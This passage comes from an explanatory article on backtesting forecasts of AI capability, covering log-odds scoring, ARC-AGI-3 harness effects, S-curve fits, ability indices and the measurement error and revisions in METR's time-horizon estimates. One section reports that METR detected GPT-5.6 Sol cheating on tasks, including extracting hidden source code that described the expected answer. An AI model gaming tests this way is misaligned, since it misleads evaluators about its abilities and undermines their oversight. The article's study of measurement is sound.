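
The gains in points grow more than thirtyfold from the first step to the last, while the gains in log-odds stay between 1.1 and 1.7. A small backtest uses 24 July 2026 as its forecast origin, the day of the Claude Opus 5 result and about four months after the benchmark's release. A straight line in points through the first record and the Opus 5 record gives a forecast of about 40% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A straight line in log-odds through the same two records gives about 66%. The actual score was 62.7%.

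That is one forecast over six weeks, chosen after the result was known. Both lines would have done badly from an earlier origin. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, so neither beat the first record. A forecaster who extrapolated the record at that point would have predicted roughly 0.5% for September and missed by 5.8 in log-odds. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and Alberto could extend the line on the chart and correctly conclude that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. In ARC Prize's November results, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%.

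### Two harnesses on the same day

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

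Astra also has several levels of reasoning effort, and its best score came from a different level on each harness. The next table lists the levels separately.

| Comparison | Points | Error rate divided by | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in March to Astra, Standard, max effort | 62.2 | 2.7 | 5.81 |
| Astra's best score on each harness (62.7% to 99.9%) | 37.2 | 373 | 6.39 |
| Astra at max effort, Standard to Adapter (62.7% to 98.6%) | 35.9 | 27 | 3.74 |
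| Astra at high effort, Standard to Adapter (54.8% to 99.9%) | 45.1 | 452 | 6.71 |

In percentage points, the gap between Astra's best scores on the two harnesses is 60% of the gain from March to September. In log-odds, the gap is larger than that gain. With the adapter's max-effort score of 98.6% instead of 99.9%, the log-odds gap shrinks to well under the six-month gain. Even rounding matters near 100%, since a published 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds.

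Log-odds are just as sensitive to small score changes at the bottom of the scale. The Decoder reported a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the benchmark was released. A later version of the technical paper, which describes a less demanding human baseline, gives 0.50%. The revision is 0.25 percentage points, or 0.70 in log-odds.

Mixing harnesses can cause a much bigger error than any of these. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 9.4 in log-odds, but the gain on the Standard harness alone is 3.0.

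The score also has a ceiling, while models can keep becoming more efficient. With the adapter and max effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, and halving its actions again would barely change its score. A forecaster interested in efficiency could instead predict the ratio of human to AI actions, which has no upper limit and suits an ordinary log error.

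### Fitting curves that level off

A forecaster who doubts that the ceiling is 100% can estimate it from the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for the record scores on five benchmarks. It fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (also S-shaped, but slower to approach its ceiling) and a straight line to each benchmark's scores, then chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

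| Benchmark | Number of records | AIC, better S-curve | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 | none |

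The ceilings of 94% and 92% are plausible for benchmarks with some faulty questions, but a ceiling of 104% is impossible, and the straight lines chosen for GSM8K and MATH must eventually pass 100%. Each S-curve has four parameters, and MMLU has only seven records to fit them to. For MMLU and GSM8K, the S-curve and the line have such similar AIC values that there is little reason to prefer either. By AIC, the S-curve is clearly better for GPQA Diamond and the line is clearly better for MATH.

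The AIC in this comparison also measures how well each curve fits past records, and a curve that fits them well can still forecast badly. A backtest would fit the curves to the first few records and score their predictions for the rest. But with seven to ten records per benchmark, estimating four parameters leaves few to score. Fixing the ceiling at 100%, or at an audited value, leaves only a starting point and a slope to estimate, so a straight line in log-odds is usually the better choice for a short series.

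### One ability scale for many benchmarks

Forecasts of a single benchmark also depend on whether AI companies train for it. ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder reports that the model's gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller on a private benchmark of similar puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the format, but forecasters of general ability should be wary of a sudden jump on one test.

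One early approach was to predict scores from the computation used to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that in 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI found scores moderately predictable from training compute, but very hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The flat start of the ARC-AGI-3 series also illustrates this difficulty. The Rosetta Stone paper adds that Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the apparent predictability depends on the metric used to measure task performance.

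*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates one ability for each AI model from all of its scores. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rescales the results. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Because σ is the inverse of the logit, the log-odds on any one benchmark are linear in ability. With a single benchmark, ability is the logit of the score.

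The researchers fitted the model by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, but models can be compared even if they took different tests, because other models' scores link those tests. Stretching or shifting all the abilities uniformly would fit equally well, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%, so the test still separates the two models, though less clearly than harder benchmarks do.

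An ability forecast can continue after any single benchmark saturates. The best model's ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so an error of 0.1 units equals roughly two months of progress. Ability also predicted the log of METR's time horizons better than the logit of GPQA Diamond scores did. It explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), against 75% for GPQA Diamond. But the researchers tested this on randomly chosen models instead of the latest ones, so the result shows how closely the two scales agree, not how well one forecasts the other.

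The backtest extrapolated the trend in the best ability as of the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The date was deliberately pessimistic, because reasoning models arrived immediately afterwards and every model that then advanced the frontier was one of them. A separate fit puts growth at 0.35 units a year before a break in April 2024 and 0.69 after it. A forecast that continued the slower rate for a year would have been about 0.34 units too low, or half a year of progress at the faster rate. The September trend already included some of the faster growth, so its error was presumably smaller.

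In a strict backtest, the forecaster would refit every ability and difficulty using only the scores available at the origin, because later scores change the estimates for earlier models. Difficulty estimates are least certain for new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little information about how hard the benchmark is, and the researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the results, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on every model's estimated ability.

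*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it will do on hard ones. It counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all solved it, and measured ability on the remaining questions. An AI judge compared pairs of solutions to the saturated questions, and its predictions of ability had 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. That baseline is easy to beat when ability is growing, but in mathematics and science the judge failed to beat it in four of ten periods. Judgments based on late-2024 models also underestimated the first reasoning models.

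### Why late forecasts look accurate

The same paper cites a study that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Once a score is close to its ceiling, almost any method predicts it to within a point or two. ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the ARC series, is an extreme case. In ARC Prize's results for 13 October to 17 November 2026, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on it. Repeating the last value would have had no error at all. (Identical scores also suggest that a few remaining tasks may be faulty or extremely hard.)

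The next table shows a constructed method that never improves. Its forecast is always 1 too low in log-odds.

| Outcome | Forecast | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.4 |

The average miss is 20.4 points over the first three forecasts and 10.9 over all six. A backtester could make the method look almost twice as accurate just by continuing the backtest after the benchmark stopped being informative.

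Scoring in log-odds removes this illusion but gives noise more influence. On a test of n independent questions, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 200 questions, it is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 99%. At 99%, solving one more question raises the logit by 0.70. A backtester can divide each log-odds error by a standard error that includes this noise, or use the penalty based on shares described earlier, which stretches the ends of the scale less.

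A backtester who wants to keep measuring errors in percentage points can divide each miss by the points left below the ceiling at the forecast origin. If a benchmark stands at 95% and the next score is 99% against a forecast of 98%, the miss is 1 of the 5 remaining points, or 20%. A miss of 10 points from a starting score of 50% is also 20%. Like MASE's divisor, the number of remaining points is known before the outcome, so dividing by it gives the forecaster no reason to shade the forecast. This weighting doesn't help when a benchmark starts near zero, because almost 100 points remain and even a tenfold miss looks tiny.

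A rolling-origin backtest contains many forecasts one release ahead and few that reach far ahead, so its average error mostly reflects short steps, including those along the flat top of the curve. Averaging the errors within each lead time, then weighting the lead times equally, gives more weight to forecasts that had to predict the climb. A forecast of 90% for a score that turned out to be 99% is still informative if it was made when the score was 5%, but not if it was made at 89%.

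The simplest remedy is to stop adding forecast origins once the score passes a limit such as 90%, the level at which Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated. The limit should apply to the score at the origin, not the outcome. Excluding outcomes above 90% would discard the forecasts that missed a sudden jump to the ceiling, which often have the worst errors in the backtest.

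## Outcomes that are uncertain, revised or beyond the measuring range

Every error measure compares a forecast with an actual value, which for AI time horizons is itself an estimate. The estimate can be noisy, it can change when METR revises its tasks or methods, and for the strongest models it can lie above the range the tasks can measure.

### How imprecise the outcomes are

A January 2026 METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors covers common misreadings of the series. The error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

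METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. They are wide because METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which most of that year's frontier progress took place. A few tasks can therefore change an estimate a lot. A commenter on the post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly three times the time horizon of o3, although it solved about 75% of METR's tasks and o3 solved about 66%.

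If a 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction, the measurement error has a standard deviation of about half a doubling (1/1.96 = 0.51). METR's later interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings.

### How measurement error lowers coverage

Suppose a forecaster states the correct distribution for the true value, normal on the log scale with spread s. The measured value equals the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation m. Its distance from the median forecast therefore has a standard deviation of √(s² + m²), which is larger than s. The forecaster's 80% interval extends 1.28s on each side, so the share of measured values it contains is

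2Φ(1.28 × s / √(s² + m²)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s and m are both half a doubling, the interval contains about 63.5% of the measured values. With a forecast spread of one doubling it contains 75%, and with two doublings 79%. A backtester who ignored measurement error would call the first forecaster badly overconfident, although the forecasts were perfect.

Forecasts with short lead times are affected most because their spread is smallest. Under the random walk assumed earlier, the spread is half a doubling at a lead time of 68 days.

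The forecast's starting value is a measurement too. If the start and the outcome each have an error of half a doubling, and r is the correlation between those errors, the log error picks up noise with a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(2(1 − r)).

That is 0.71 doublings if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.5 if their correlation r is 0.5, and 0.22 if r is 0.9. The METR note describes the error bars on comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller", which suggests a moderate correlation, so half a doubling is a reasonable working figure.

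This correlation also weakens the complaint in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. If most of the error is common to both models, their intervals can overlap even when the models clearly differ.

### Widening the forecast or correcting the score

One remedy is to forecast the measured value by replacing the spread s with √(s² + m²), then apply any proper scoring rule as usual. For Claude Opus 4.5, with m = 0.54, the 80% interval widens from 62–365 minutes to 55–411, and the forecast probability below the outcome falls from 86% to 83%. The change is small because the assumed spread was already wide.

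Widening assumes that the measurement error has a known size, averages zero and is unrelated to the forecast error. It also assumes that the forecaster's spread doesn't already include it, which is often false. A forecaster who estimates volatility from METR's published values is measuring real shocks and noise together. If each step adds a real shock of standard deviation σ and the measurement errors are independent, the measured change over h steps has variance

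hσ² + 2m².

Measurement noise affects only the measurements at the start and end of the forecast period, so it doesn't accumulate with each step. Suppose the standard deviations of the true one-step change, σ, and of the measurement noise, m, are both half a doubling. A forecaster who multiplies the one-step variance, 0.75, by nine gets a standard deviation of 2.6 doublings at nine steps. The correct standard deviation for the measured value is 1.7 doublings.

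The other remedy is to correct the score instead of the forecast. Under the same assumptions about the error, the expected squared log error against the measured value equals the expected squared log error against the true value plus m², so the backtester can subtract m². In the running example, this lowers the mean squared log error from 0.95 to 0.70 and the root mean squared log error from 0.98 doublings to 0.84. Every method gets the same deduction, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction holds only on average, so a single good forecast can end up with a negative squared error. Subtracting a constant doesn't work for absolute error or the CRPS, because the effect of noise on them depends on how far the forecast was from the truth.

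Drawing many possible outcomes from METR's interval, scoring the forecast against each and averaging the results doubles the upward bias in the expected squared error, from m² to 2m². The measured value already contains one error, and each draw adds another.

### Errors that push in one direction

Neither remedy works if the measurements are all wrong in the same direction. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how its statistical choices affect the results. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models.

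| Change to the method | Effect on the time horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Other curve shapes, recent models | up to −35% | up to −0.62 |
| Only tasks METR has kept private, Claude Opus 4.6 | −40% | −0.74 |
| Allowing for noise in human times, frontier models | about −30% (0 to −60%) | about −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |

The curve shape matters because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. These failures flatten METR's curve, and for a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When the analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

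The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts by skilled people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates for tasks on which nobody has been timed fall within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks it lists as longest.

METR found that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. The direction of an error still matters for a backtest, because if recent outcomes are too high and older ones are about right, measured growth is too fast and a fast trend scores better than it should.

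### What a revision does to a finished backtest

In January 2026 METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. It also moved to new testing software, which affected the estimates much less than the task changes did. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, but the one for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

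In the running example, the original values for both the starting point and the outcomes give the 207-day trend log errors of 0.50, 0.51 and 1.05 doublings, an average of 0.69. With the new values, the average is 0.97, about 40% higher, even though the forecasting method and the AI models are the same.

METR published another change on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on slope that made each model's curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed older ones less. Using the same edition for the start and the outcome therefore doesn't cancel this error.

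A backtester should state which edition every value comes from. The fairest outcome to score a published forecast against is a value from the edition its author used. Such a value isn't always available, because METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks and now measures new models only on those tasks.

### Converting between old and new scales

If the old edition has no value for a model, the backtester needs a rule for converting one scale to the other. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested two such conversions in an audit of public evidence on AI progress. The audit covers 62 AI models, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026. For models with scores on both versions, Costa fitted

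g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + noise,

where g is the scale, such as a logarithm. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount, and growth on the old scale carries over unchanged. Any other β stretches or compresses growth.

For METR's two editions, the β estimated from seven models is 1.206 on the log₂ scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, so a trend that doubled every 207 days on the old scale would double every 172 days on the new one. A correct forecast of three doublings on the old scale would appear about 0.6 doublings too low on the new one.

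Removing any one model left β between 1.126 and 1.275, but the result may still depend on two old models. METR's January table gives both values for seven models, and a line through them has a slope of about 1.26, which falls to 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4. The new edition therefore looks much more like a simple shift among models with time horizons of about an hour or more.

The other conversion used six models to relate MMLU, the general-knowledge test, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale the slope β was 0.976 (0.793 to 1.159), close to the value of 1 that a pure shift would give. In raw percentage points it was 1.312, so a 10-point gain on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On a log scale it was 1.984. A forecast of the gain in log-odds could therefore carry over to MMLU-Pro with only a shift, while a forecast of the gain in points would also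 need rescaling.

Both samples are very small. Costa calculates that they could reliably detect a β only if it differed from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 31 models for METR's editions and 23 for MMLU. The statistical test on MMLU had about a 6% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed, so the finding of "no stretch" is weak. Costa also treats the old scores as exact and notes that MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options, so the two benchmarks may not measure the same ability.

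Another reason for caution about pooling outcomes is that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). A flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence, however many models the backtest includes. Only seven models had both a METR time horizon and a published estimate of training computation, which leaves very little data for testing forecasts that relate the two.

Corrections to a benchmark's questions create the same problem. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. If a model scores higher on the corrected set than a forecast made for the original predicted, some of the difference may come from the corrections. A backtester can separate that effect from forecast error only by rescoring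 older models on the corrected problems.

### Scoring "at least 16 hours"

METR's longest tasks are about 30 hours long. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the same day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Entering this outcome as exactly 16 hours would penalise a forecast of 30 hours that may have been right. Leaving it out would remove the fastest progress from the backtest and favour slow trends. Instead, the backtester can score the probability that the forecast placed above the measuring limit L, as with levels not yet reached. The log score is −ln(1 − F(L)) for an outcome at or above L, and outcomes below L keep their ordinary log score. This is the log score of what the backtester can observe, so it remains proper. The CRPS integral stops at L, and for single-number forecasts any value above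 L counts as L.

The next table applies this to the earlier trends from 60 minutes, using the random-walk spread and the 438 days from the forecast origin to 8 May 2026.

| Assumed doubling time | Median forecast (hours) | Probability above 16 hours | Log score (nats) | Capped log error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 4.3 | 7% | 2.68 | 1.88 |
| 131 days | 10.2 | 30% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
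| 89 days | 30.3 | 77% | 0.27 | 0 |

The 89-day trend scores best, which is the right result given this evidence. If the backtester had treated the outcome as exactly 16 hours, the 131-day trend would have scored best instead, with an error of 0.66 doublings against 0.92 for the 89-day trend.

An outcome known only as a lower bound can count only against forecasts that were too low. A forecast of a thousand-year time horizon would get a perfect score on such an outcome, so a backtest also needs outcomes below the measuring limit. It should apply the same limit, chosen in advance, to every outcome.

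### When the outcome depends on how METR treats cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because METR couldn't settle on a measurement or a bound. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

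METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest and lowest figures differ by more than 4.5 doublings, about four times the largest error in the running example.

The choice also determines which trend wins. The next table uses the date of METR's report, 487 days after the forecast origin.

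| Assumed doubling time | Forecast (hours) | Log error, cheating fails | Log error, cheating discarded | Log error, cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5.1 | 1.15 | 3.80 | over 5.7 |
| 131 days | 13.2 | −0.22 | 2.43 | over 4.3 |
| 89 days | 44.4 | −1.97 | 0.68 | over 2.6 |

The 131-day trend is the most accurate if cheating counts as failure, and the 89-day trend is the most accurate otherwise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That inference is reasonable for assessing risk, but a backtest is circular if the trend helps choose the outcome it is tested against.

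The standard method is the best default, because METR chose it before seeing GPT-5.6 Sol. A backtester could also report the score with and without that model. If the ranking of the trends changes, the backtest doesn't establish which trend is better.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), may replace some of these uncertain outcomes. The rest of its title describes those capabilities as harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should raise the upper limit. The open-ended ones may change what the series measures, so anyone scoring old forecasts on the new edition will need another conversion.

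### The smallest error worth interpreting

In an outside check on METR's estimates, Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models with two statistical models that let difficulty for AI rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They held out groups of related tasks, predicted the results on them and scored the predictions with proper scoring rules. Both statistical models scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting.

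The improvement came mostly from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For these models, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of tasks. A backtest that begins with GPT-4 uses one of the least certain values in the series as its starting point.

The three methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AI models. This agreement may not extend to METR's headline method, which, unlike the study's baseline, doesn't give every AI model the same slope. METR's own analysis implies that a common slope would put Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. For most individual AI models, Nguyen and Fithian couldn't tell which method was better, and the evidence became clear only when they pooled all 26.

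Repeated attempts by an AI model at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have only successes or only failures. The actual share was 83%. Running a model more times on the same tasks would therefore do little to narrow the error bars.

If the measurement error is half a doubling, it could account for all of a single log error of up to about one doubling. In the running example, the error for o3 (0.77) is below that level, and the errors for GPT-5 (1.04) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.09) are barely above it. According to the METR note on misreadings, differences of 10% or 20% between models (up to about a quarter of a doubling) mean very little.

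When two forecasts of the same outcome are compared on the log scale, the better one is on the same side of their midpoint as the outcome. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 131-day trend forecasts about 255 minutes and the 89-day trend about 500, and their midpoint is about 358. The measured value of 320 is below that, so the 131-day trend did better. But if METR's interval is roughly lognormal, there is still a nearly 40% chance that the true value is above 358, which would make the 89-day forecast the better one. The 131-day trend is more clearly better than the 207-day trend, because their midpoint is 195 minutes and the chance that the true value is below that is only about 9%.

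Growth rates are easier to judge over long periods, because measurement error stays roughly the same size while growth adds up. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose by 2.4 doublings in nine months. If the measurement at each end has an independent error of half a doubling, that growth is uncertain by about 29%. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon rose by 10.8 doublings in six years, and the same errors make the growth uncertain by about 7%.
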